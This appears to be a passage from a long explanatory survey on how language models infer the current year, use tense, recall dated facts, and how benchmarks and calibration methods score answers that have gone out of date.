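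Old text probably distorts the tense test less than it distorts a question about who is prime minister, because it seldom mentions recent years. Articles from 2016 can make a model more likely to name the wrong prime minister, but they contain few sentences beginning "In 2022 there". Most sentences about 2022 come from people writing in that year or later, and the later they write, the more often they use the past tense.

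OLMo 2's developers have published its training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the model with word counts from that data. Pretraining had two stages, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In a sample of each collection, the researchers counted how often each verb form followed the exact words "In [year] there", and found the year at which the past tense stopped being the more common form. They also counted, more loosely, years and verbs that appeared anywhere in the same sentence.

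| Source of the estimate | Year after stage 1 | Year after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The years don't match exactly, but all four estimates jump between the two stages, and the years the models assume stay fairly stable within each stage. This is good evidence that a model learns its tense from how writers use verbs. It also means developers can move the year forward with relatively little text at the end of pretraining.

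### Asking the model what year it is

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for models that can follow instructions.

Base models were bad at naming the current year. OLMo 2 7B switched tense at 2024 but named 2016 on average. OLMo 2 1B averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 for every prompt, and their probability for that year was about ten times higher than for the years they had named before.

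Fine-tuning might have this effect because the model learns to answer questions, or because the examples contain the right year. To find out, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B again after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model now consistently answered 2021, though with a probability of only 19 per cent. They then restored the examples and added a constant to every year in them. When they added 200, the model answered 2223, and with seven other constants its answer also shifted by the amount added, to within a year. So fine-tuning without years in the examples is enough to make a model settle on one year, but when the examples do contain years, they largely determine which one.

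### Trying to move both years

A developer who wants a model to behave as if it were 2026 would want both years to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a system prompt, fine-tuning on shifted years, and weight editing, which changes a few of the model's parameters directly, all on OLMo 2 1B. For the system prompt, they used "The current year is" followed by one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. They tested the other two methods on eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

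| Method | Declarative current year | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Correct for 94.6% of targets | Correct for 1.7% of targets |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one of eight |
| Editing the declarative year | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

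The 94.6 per cent figure is for a model fine-tuned with a similar system prompt. A model without that fine-tuning got the year right for 50.7 per cent of targets and was off by 6.8 years on average.

The 1.7 per cent is six years out of 351, and it may overstate the effect because the associative current year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt. A few targets were therefore bound to match.

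Fine-tuning on shifted years didn't move the associative year back. It stayed at 2020 for every target before then. It moved forward to 2040 for the target 2041 and to 2050 for the target 2058, while for 2223 it was 2022. Across all the years in the test, the choices of tense by the 2041 and 2058 models fitted their targets worse than chance. Their average errors were 1.24 and 1.52, while a model that always gave past and future equal chances would score 0.69.

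van Adrichem and colleagues also tried system prompts on newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 27B named the target year every time, and its tense matched for 53.3 per cent of targets, the best result of all. Qwen 3.5 9B also named the year every time, but its tense matched for only 1.1 per cent. Size was a poor guide, since Gemma 3 4B did better on tense than Gemma 3 27B. The most capable commercial models are much larger than any of these, and some of them may well do better.

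This gap matters for re-anchoring because a model whose system prompt gives the year as 2026 can name the year correctly and still favour "In 2025 there is". If it does the same in a full answer, it may write "In 2025 the prime minister is Keir Starmer", which has a date but sounds like a claim about the present. But the experiments measured only single words after a short opening, so they don't show how often this would happen in a conversation.

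### Where the model turns a year into a tense

The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's state. Attention heads copy information from the states of earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks then transform each token's state separately. Researchers can find out what a part of the model does by switching it off or by replacing its output with the output from a different prompt.

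In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in the year's state that decides the tense. They took pairs of prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, and copied the value along that direction from one prompt to the other. At each layer from 4 to 22, they found a direction that switched the verb to the tense of the other year. A random direction gave the expected tense for only 14 per cent of pairs, those in which both years take the same tense.

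In the early layers, the direction also worked when the value came from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", so it isn't purely about time. Using a number from a sum worked less and less well in later layers, perhaps because the model had by then separated dates from other numbers.

The results for the declarative year were less consistent. The effects of switching off parts of the model depended on whether the prompt said "current year" or "date today", and on whether it was a question or an unfinished statement. The token that mattered most was often the first one in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time. This may partly explain why no method shifted both years, since editing the part of a model that determines whether it treats "2025" as past or future does not change its answer to "What year is it?"

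### Facts lag behind the tense

If a model consistently assumed the same present, the facts it gave would match the tense it used. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the most recently appointed British prime minister. They worded each in three ways and counted an answer as current if it was correct at the training cutoff, around 2023.

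The two base versions of OLMo 2 gave the current answer 4 per cent of the time, a real but older answer 81 per cent, and a made-up answer 15 per cent. They were trained on text up to the end of 2023 and switched tense at 2023 or 2024. This result resembles the invented table in which Johnson came out ahead of Starmer.

After fine-tuning, the share of current answers rose to 25 per cent and made-up answers fell to 5 per cent. But the models now refused 54 per cent of the prompts. In the terms used here, fine-tuning replaced many stale answers with withholding. (This is a small test, with 54 prompts per model and only two sizes of model.)

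A model can also fail to connect an event with its date. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 was more likely to continue in the past tense, even though its training data ended in 2023 and the Games were in 2026. The past tense dominated across 29 events from 2010 to 2028. The model therefore seems to need the year itself in the text to distinguish past from future.

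### How a stated year selects an answer

When a prompt states a year, a model can often find the fact that goes with it. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct endings, but adding "In 2010" picks out Real Madrid and "In 2020" picks out Juventus. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how this works in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using TempLAMA, a collection of dated facts from 2010 to 2020. The study kept only facts for which a model gave different correct answers for at least two of those years, so it doesn't measure how often models succeed.

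The researchers first prevented certain words in the prompt from attending to the year. The correct answer became less probable when the tokens of the person's name couldn't attend to "2010" in the early and middle layers, and when the last word of the prompt, "for", couldn't attend to it from the middle layers onward. Preventing "played" from attending to it made little difference. Information about the year therefore reaches the last word, where the model makes its prediction, both directly and through the name.

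Niwa and colleagues tested how the year affects the model's internal state for a name by running pairs of prompts that differed only in the year. They saved the state of the name's last token from one run and put it into the other. In the Ronaldo example, the state for "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt would go into the 2020 prompt. The swap raised the score of the answer for the saved state's year, lowered the score of the other year's answer, and hardly changed the scores of the person's other teams or jobs. By the middle layers, then, the model's state for the name is closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to plain "Ronaldo".

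This result might have come from a general signal for "2010" that is the same for everybody. To test that, the researchers used other people's names to estimate the average difference in the model's internal state between the two years, then added it to the state for the name. This reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

At the last word of the prompt, the model then has to retrieve the right kind of fact from the name, since Ronaldo in 2010 had a nationality as well as a club. Different attention heads do this for different relations. When Niwa and colleagues removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had read from the name, the model's top answer changed in 52 to 67 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Removing the contributions of comparable random heads changed it in only 8 to 12 per cent.

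To test the direct route, they transferred only the information that attention had carried from the year to the last word. This recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the difference between the two answers' scores. When they froze the feed-forward blocks at the last word, the same transfer recovered 1 per cent or less. So attention carries the year to the last word, and the feed-forward blocks there turn it into a higher score for one team than another.

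The two routes work in parallel. In three of the four models, the sum of their separate effects was within 5 per cent of their joint effect, and in the fourth it was within 7 per cent. Together they accounted for 69 to 90 per cent of the year's influence. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 per cent of the effect for facts about positions people had held, but only 20 to 46 per cent for facts about sports teams.

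### Heads that respond to dates

Some attention heads seem to specialize in facts tied to a particular year. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that it needs to complete prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", but not to recall facts that never change. They found two such heads in Llama 2 and one each in Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3.

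| Model | Probability of the correct dated fact, before → after switching the heads off | Same for unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The columns differ clearly, but the heads are only part of the mechanism. Even Phi-3 kept nearly three quarters of its probability for the right dated answer without its temporal head. This fits several parallel routes better than a single place where the model stores time.

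The heads also responded, though more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one case, Park and colleagues took a head's output from prompts the model had answered correctly and added it to a prompt the model had got wrong. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in the year in the prompt.

*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) partly disagrees with Niwa and colleagues about where the year takes effect. In Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues found that the state of the subject's last token was almost the same whichever year the prompt gave, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8 (1 means the same direction). They concluded that the model first retrieves the subject without regard to time, and that the year changes the answer only later, at the end of the prompt.

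The results may conflict less than the conclusions do. Replacing the name's state had its greatest effect in the middle layers, which come after the layers that Huang and colleagues compared, and a small difference in direction can still matter. When they cut off the year's information in layers 2 to 8, the share of facts for which an edited model got both the old and the new answer right fell from 74 to 23 per cent. Cutting it off in later layers did not cause a similar drop. The model evidently has to take in the year in its early layers, even if the effect on the answer appears later.

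### When the prompt gives no year

Much of this evidence comes from prompts that state a year, whereas ordinary text often says "now" or just uses the present tense. Huang and colleagues came closest to an ordinary question with a prompt that had no date. They edited Llama 3 8B to store both an old and a new answer to the same question, and tested different versions of the edit on 100 facts. When the edit used only dated prompts, the model gave the new answer to undated questions 39 per cent of the time. Adding an undated prompt to the edit raised this to 74 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the past fell only from 77 to 72 per cent.

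A model's answer to an undated question is partly a default that developers can change without erasing the older fact. Developers still need a source for the default, and the default will become outdated like any other answer.

Another limitation is that Niwa and colleagues only used prompts that began with the year. These models read from left to right, so in "Who did Ronaldo play for in 2010?" the model's internal state at the name can't contain the year, and the model has to use another mechanism. Niwa and colleagues also didn't test languages other than English or dates more specific than a year.

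No experiment described here traces the word "currently" through a model. In "In 2010, Ronaldo played for", the model can use the year from the prompt when processing both the name and the last word. "Ronaldo currently plays for" gives no year, so the model may fall back on its associative current year, on the most common answer in its training data, or on a default from fine-tuning. The closest test is the "most recent" questions, which base models mostly answered with information from earlier years than their use of tense implied.

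## Benchmark tests of questions whose answers change

The test in which OLMo 2 gave mostly outdated answers covered only 18 facts. Benchmarks test many models on hundreds or thousands of questions and score the answers against a key. When the correct answers change over time, the scores depend on which date the testers assume, how long each answer in the key stays correct, and how much credit an outdated answer gets.

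### What the testers have to decide

The right answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" depends on the date. It was Keir Starmer on 19 July 2026 and Andy Burnham two days later. If testers don't state which date a question refers to, they usually mean the day they wrote the answer key, but the model may assume a different year.

The answer key also needs the period in which each answer holds. Starmer's period has a start and an end, while Burnham's has only a start so far. With these periods, testers can mark the same question for any date. A key without them goes out of date as training text does, and a model that correctly names Burnham loses a mark because the key still lists Starmer. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that ageing benchmarks penalize up-to-date models in this way.

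The testers must then decide how to mark "Keir Starmer" in December 2026. They can mark it wrong, like a made-up name. They can count it separately as outdated, which is more informative because a web search would probably correct an outdated name. Or they can accept it if the model attaches a date, as in "In 2025 it was Keir Starmer".

### From dated questions to weekly ones

Early benchmarks put the date in the question, so a model can do well on them without knowing what year it is. TimeQA (2021) uses facts with known start and end dates to ask who held a post or played for a team at a stated time. It has about 20,000 questions in each version, according to *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026). SituatedQA (2021) added questions whose answers depend on when somebody asks them.

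StreamingQA (2022) used fourteen years of time-stamped news to compare models that answered from memory with models that could read the articles. RealTime QA took new questions from each week's news, so the question date was always the present. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had to choose these questions by hand, and that the updates have stopped because this cost too much. FreshQA is smaller, with 600 questions written by people and an answer key that its developers update. Some of its answers don't change, so it can also test whether a model doubts facts that it should simply state.

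*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how fast their answers change and records whether that rate depends on the context.

### Questions that say "three years ago"

*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024) tested whether models answer questions as well when given a relative date instead of a year. The study used about 27,000 questions that contained a year, generated from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. The main models were text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, and Alpaca 7B, a small open model. Both answered 2021 when asked what year it was, so the researchers counted back from 2021 to convert each year, so that "in 2018" would become "3 years ago".

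Accuracy fell by 23 to 30 per cent for Alpaca and by 24 to 35 per cent for text-davinci-003, depending on the measure. For example, text-davinci-003 correctly named the state Tuscany joined in 1859, but answered "Unknown" when the question used "162 years ago" instead of the year.

The models could do the subtraction when asked for it separately. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the training text causes the problem. Relative dates in that text usually appear without the document date they depend on, so models may learn to ignore relative dates and rely on matching years.

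This is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't examine any training data. When they replaced the relative dates with random ones, accuracy fell by a further 26 per cent for Alpaca and 44 per cent for text-davinci-003, which wouldn't have happened if the models had ignored relative dates altogether. The extra step of converting the date may also explain part of the loss. But the conjecture fits the experiments on OLMo 2, which seemed to tell past from future only when the text contained the year itself.

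The test probably understates the difficulty for users. Each relative date was counted from the year the model assumed, but a user who asks about "three years ago" counts from the day of the question. If the model assumes a year that is two years behind, it will answer for the wrong year even if it subtracts correctly.

Both models are long out of date, but six later ones showed the same effect. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) found that models failed on 28 to 50 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly with a year when the question used a relative date instead. The figure was 30 per cent for GPT-4 and 50 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. This measure can only show losses, because it leaves out questions that a model got right only with the relative date.

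The 2025 study also removed the date altogether, which lowered performance by 40 to 49 per cent. Five of the six models did worse with no date than with a relative one, whereas the 2024 study had found the opposite. The later models therefore made some use of phrases such as "three years ago". They also did 1 to 5 per cent better when the year came at the start of the question. This would fit the finding that a model can add the year to its internal state for a name only if it has already read the year.

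Sobhani and colleagues tested relative dates that a model can work out without knowing today's date. Their benchmark, TIDE, covers 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. It includes 463 questions about a time before or after a stated date. In one, models are told that a policy of 2 June 2016 let airline crew bring in goods worth up to 300 dollars, and are asked what changed nine years later. The limit fell to 150 dollars in June 2025. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that it had risen to 400 dollars in 2024, and Qwen 3.6 35B that it had risen to 500 in 2023.

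The nine models got between 4 and 12 per cent of these questions fully right without the relevant documents in the prompt, and between 36 and 68 per cent with them. The low scores without documents may mean only that the models had never learned the customs rules. The scores with documents are better evidence of trouble with dates, though the models also had to find the right clause in a long text. The questions are built around a stated starting date, so the results don't apply to an old article that says "nine years later" without one.

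### Asking since when an answer holds

A model can name the right person and still be wrong about when that person took over. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, TDBench, that checks both the name and the date. It uses databases with fields for the start and end dates of each row, such as a list of national leaders. For a question about the present, the software picks the row with no end date and turns it into an ordinary question. When somebody updates the database, the software can produce a new answer key. This avoids the weekly work that ended RealTime QA's updates.

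The model has to give its answer and the date from which that answer is true. In one example, a model names the right Swedish monarch but gives the wrong start date for the reign. This gets full marks under the usual rule but none under the stricter rule, which also requires the right date.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and start date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
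| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 56.9% | 35.2% |

These results are for questions from Wikipedia. On questions about same-sex marriage laws, the average fell further, from 83.5 to 40.7 per cent. The stricter rule also changes the ranking. GPT-4o gives the most correct answers, but Llama 3.1 70B gives the most correct answers with a correct date. Another language model judged whether the dates were correct, and it agreed with people about 91 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

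Re-anchoring needs the date of the source, not the start date. A model can truthfully write "In March 2025 the prime minister was Keir Starmer" without knowing when he took office, but that answer would get no credit under TDBench's stricter rule. Kim and colleagues treat phrases such as "As of 2025" as unrelated to the start date, and their judge is meant to disregard them. The results are still a warning for re-anchoring, because a model that invents start dates may also invent source dates.

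### Outdated medical advice and "I don't know"

Unlike TDBench, TempoMed-Bench separates old answers from other mistakes. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. It has 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that changed, each with five options: the newer guideline's advice, the older guideline's advice, two plausible wrong answers, and "I don't know". Language models found the differences between guidelines and wrote the questions. The researchers asked each model every question with the options in three different orders.

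| Model | Up to date | Outdated | Other wrong | Invalid | "I don't know" | Right when it chose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 8.89% | 2.50% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 8.98% | 0.00% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 9.12% | 36.67% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.32% | 15.86% | 6.20% | 0.00% | 31.62% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.64% | 23.81% | 16.09% | 0.00% | 0.46% | 60% |

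The last column, calculated from the others, excludes "I don't know" and invalid answers. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were outdated advice, so it usually had information about the subject but not the latest version.

The benchmark's accuracy score counts only up-to-date answers, so GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o gave outdated advice half as often as GPT-5 and was slightly more likely to be right when it chose an answer. The contrast is clearer between the two Qwen models: the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy is 13 points lower than the smaller model's, but it was right more often when it answered.

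An alternative scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know" or an invalid answer, and subtracts points for a wrong one. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4o when the penalty is below about 3 points. With the 4-point penalty from the earlier examples, GPT-5 averages −0.01 and GPT-4o +0.08. A clinic that worries about outdated treatments could reasonably prefer GPT-4o, the older and weaker model, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

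Guan and colleagues also asked about the older guidelines, naming the year of each. Models were only 25 to 54 per cent as accurate on these questions as on questions about the newer guidelines. A model asked what a 2018 guideline recommended will therefore often give later advice, which makes its answers unreliable when they are re-anchored to an earlier date.

In another test, the model judged whether a statement agreed with the most recent guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. For each pair of guidelines, it judged the old advice and the new advice once for each of the 27 years. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right year for 3.6 per cent of pairs, and its answers followed no consistent pattern for 78 per cent. The standard is strict, since a few stray answers out of 54 can spoil a pattern, but 3.6 per cent is still very low.

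Accuracy was gradually lower for guidelines that had been updated more recently, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have had more time to be cited, and so appear more often in training data. A model is therefore likely to be weakest on the advice that changed most recently, even if the change came before its cutoff.

Search tools helped the models less than one might expect. The researchers tried ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, and Biomni, a biomedical agent.

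| Model and tools | Newer guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without tools are higher than in the first test, and almost exactly match the share of right answers when the model chose an answer. This suggests the researchers left out "I don't know" and invalid answers here. If so, the table can't show whether search made the models more or less willing to answer.

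GPT-5 with ToolUniverse gained 5.6 points on newer guidelines and 14.1 on older ones, but Biomni made GPT-5 worse on the newer ones. In one failed case, the software found the right guideline, but a general web search then added documents that conflicted with it. Guan and colleagues think such conflicts are the main reason for the small gains. They did not adapt the tools to prioritize the guideline in force, so a better search system might do more.

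### One question under three scoring rules

A model whose evidence ends in December 2025 could be asked the prime minister question in December 2026. The chance that Starmer is still in office is about 63 per cent by the earlier estimate. The model can answer "Keir Starmer", or "In December 2025 it was Keir Starmer", or "I don't know who it is now".

Here are three simplified rules for marking it:

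- *Current answer only.* An answer scores 1 if it correctly says who holds the office on the question date, and 0 otherwise.
- *Answer with a date.* An answer scores 1 if it names somebody and gives a date on which that person held the office, and 0 otherwise.
- *Penalty for a wrong name.* The right name for the question date scores 1, a wrong one loses 4, and no name scores 0. The marker ignores any date in the answer.

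| Answer | Current answer only | Answer with a date | Penalty for a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keir Starmer" | 0.63 | 0 | −0.84 |
| "In December 2025 it was Keir Starmer" | 0 | 1 | −0.84 |
| "I don't know who it is now" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are expected scores before anyone checks who is in office. The flat guess scores highest under the first rule, the dated answer under the second, and withholding an answer under the third, although the model has the same information in all three columns.

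TempoMed-Bench's accuracy score resembles the first rule. A guess can't lose points under that rule, so guessing raises the expected score even if the chance of being right is 5 per cent. Training a model to do well on such a score would teach it to guess. Under the third rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80 per cent.

TIDE's rule is closer to the second. If the key for an open-ended question contains one date, an answer with a wrong date or no date scores 0, even if its content is right. The right date earns half a point, and the right content earns the other half. Withholding an answer also scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest average of the nine models when it answered from memory, at 26 per cent, and the highest when software retrieved the documents, at 58 per cent. Sobhani and colleagues attribute the low score partly to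 its refusals, which they consider safer than confident wrong answers, though their scoring does not make that distinction.

The third rule wrongly treats a true statement about 2025 as a false statement about 2026. A fairer test would record the name in the model's answer, the date attached to it, and whether the answer included a claim that the person was still in office. Testers could then score each combination by how useful it is to their users.

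### Late-2026 models and Vietnam's new map

Newer models have replaced every system in the results so far, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models still lose accuracy on recent facts. *FinCutBench* (2026) adds 200 finance questions a month. A program generates 130 of them from data series, and GPT writes the other 70 from reports. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined over time on questions about reports, economic indicators and markets.

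ViAdminShift tests whether models use new facts they have learned. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. Official tables list where every old commune or ward belongs after the change, so the answer key has exact answers and a precise date. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

One benchmark first asked models which province an old ward belongs to "after the 2025 reorganization". At least 20 models named the new province for at least half of the sampled wards. The benchmark then asked the same question without mentioning the reorganization or a date, and 14 of those 20 models gave the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among models whose software gave them no date, with 52 per cent.

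Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question often produced the new answer. Six models then gave only the new province every time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 45 per cent of wards and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 20 per cent. An outdated answer to a question without a date is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned the change.

The word "currently" had a similar effect on some models. When the question gave only the ward and its old district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named only the old province in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. When the question began with the Vietnamese for "currently", these two models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 put the new province first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. A meaningless prefix made little difference. These models evidently took "currently" in a user's question to mean a time after the reform.

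One objection is that a question about an abolished district is partly about the past, so the old province is a reasonable answer. Phan and Nguyen checked this by using the wards' new names instead. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, so the objection seems right for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Haiku 5.5 did so for 49 per cent.

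The scoring rule mattered here too. Fable 5.1 mentioned the new province in 86 per cent of its answers to plain questions about old addresses, but gave it alone in only 2 per cent. Usually it gave the old province and added that it had changed. The remaining 14 per cent of answers gave the old province without any sign that it was outdated. A program that checks only the first province named would mark most of the answers that mention the new province as outdated, although a person reading the whole answer would learn the right one.

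The testers also have to know what date the model has been given. Some services add the current date to the system prompt without telling the user. GPT-5.5 had the current date in all seven checks that Phan and Nguyen made, so it had a date even in the tests "without a date". According to their summary of *Dating the Model* (2026), changing only this hidden date moved scores by up to 14 points on standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the date shouldn't matter.

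ViAdminShift also includes wards whose province stayed the same. When the question mentioned a recent date, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on this group fell by 18 to 21 points. A test with only changed facts would have shown the benefit of adding the date but missed this drop.

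## Tests of whether models know which facts may have expired

A model has to distinguish facts that may have expired from those that probably haven't if it is to warn users about the prime minister but not about the capital of France. Its ordinary confidence is a poor guide, because confidence can be justifiably high for an answer that matches the training data but is now out of date. Researchers have looked for better signals in models' descriptions of their own knowledge and in their internal states.

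### Why confidence isn't enough

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

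An unchanged model can pass this test when its training data ends and fail it three years later. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tested T5, a language model that answered from memory and had been trained on answers from 2018. Its accuracy was 36 per cent against the 2018 answers but only 17 per cent against those for 2021, and its calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.26. About half of the 322 questions in the 2021 test had new answers by then.

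A model's confidence that a fact still holds should depend on how sure it is of the fact it recalls, how often that kind of fact changes, and how much time has passed. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that its sources named Smith as chief executive in mid-2025. By the survival formula, a chief executive has a 69 per cent chance of still being in the job a year and a half later. The model's confidence at that point that Smith still runs the company should be about 0.95 × 0.69, or 66 per cent. Most models don't apply this discount, although Dhingra and colleagues trained a version of T5 on dated text, and its uncertainty rises for later years.

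Zhang and Choi trained a separate model to predict how long a fact lasts, then lowered T5's confidence by multiplying it by the predicted chance that the fact would last at least three years. This cut T5's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.13. For a system that looked up its answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the error fell from 0.43 to 0.24.

Much of the improvement came from being less confident about everything. Lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount, regardless of the kind of fact, still reduced the errors to 0.18 and 0.26. The discount formula also ignored how long a fact had already been true. If a coach usually stays four years and had been in the job for three by 2018, the formula allowed for another four years instead of one.

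Unlike calibration error, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every confidence value would change the calibration error but not the AUROC. The discount left T5's AUROC at 0.77 and raised the Wikipedia system's only from 0.63 to 0.65, so it was much better at setting the overall level of confidence than at identifying expired answers.

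### Telling lasting answers from changing ones

The discount depends on how likely a fact is to change, which a model might be able to estimate itself. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a dataset called EverGreenQA. Trained linguists wrote answers to factual questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant, and labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer lasts or "mutable" if it changes. Most of these questions were mutable, so the researchers generated another 1,449 evergreen ones, which the linguists checked. The full set has 4,757 questions in seven languages, with 1,270 reserved for testing.

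The researchers gave twelve language models ten examples and asked them for a yes-or-no judgment on each test question. They also trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on the rest of the data. The scores below are weighted F1, averaged over the seven languages. Weighted F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best possible score.

| System | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5, the trained classifier | 0.906 |
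| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

Good general models performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the same linguists' labels. So a model can often identify a question whose answer changes when asked directly. Its uncertainty while answering is a much weaker indicator. Across eleven models, two standard measures of uncertainty had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with the label.

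The label is hard to assign from the wording alone. The classifier mistakenly labeled the answer to "How many works has Stephen King written?" as lasting and the answer to "What is the area of Liechtenstein?" as changing. Superlatives such as "biggest" and "oldest" caused errors in both directions. Some labels also depend on facts that aren't in the question. For example, the number of books an author has written stops changing when the author dies.

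Pletenev and colleagues then tested whether the classifier's output, the evergreen score, helps predict whether Llama 3.1 8B has answered correctly. They combined it with five measures of uncertainty on six sets of questions. The evergreen score, alone or in combination, gave the best or joint-best result in 16 of 18 comparisons. But it raised AUROC by at most 0.03 for the best method on each set, and on its own it had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about chance level. This isn't surprising, because only about 10 per cent of the questions had changing answers, and models also get questions about permanent facts wrong.

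Whether GPT-4o searched the web correlated more strongly with the linguists' labels (0.66) and the classifier's predictions (0.77) than with any measure of uncertainty (at most 0.36). OpenAI's product therefore behaved as if it considered how likely an answer was to change, though the test doesn't show whether the model had learned to do this or the surrounding software imposed it.

### A signal for drifted facts inside the model

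A label such as "mutable" doesn't depend on when a model's training ended. The answer to "Who coaches this team?" is mutable both on the day of the cutoff and five years later, but the model is much more likely to have the wrong name five years later. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of drift, meaning that a fact has changed since a particular model's cutoff.

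The test has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took and left their posts. The facts cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies, and each question is about a year between 2010 and 2026. Six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 answered the questions, and their answers were compared with the Wikidata record of April 2026.

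In one example, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onward. The question is who coaches the team in 2026.

| Training cutoff | Model's answer | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct | No change since the cutoff, right answer |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism | No change since the cutoff, but the model names a former coach |
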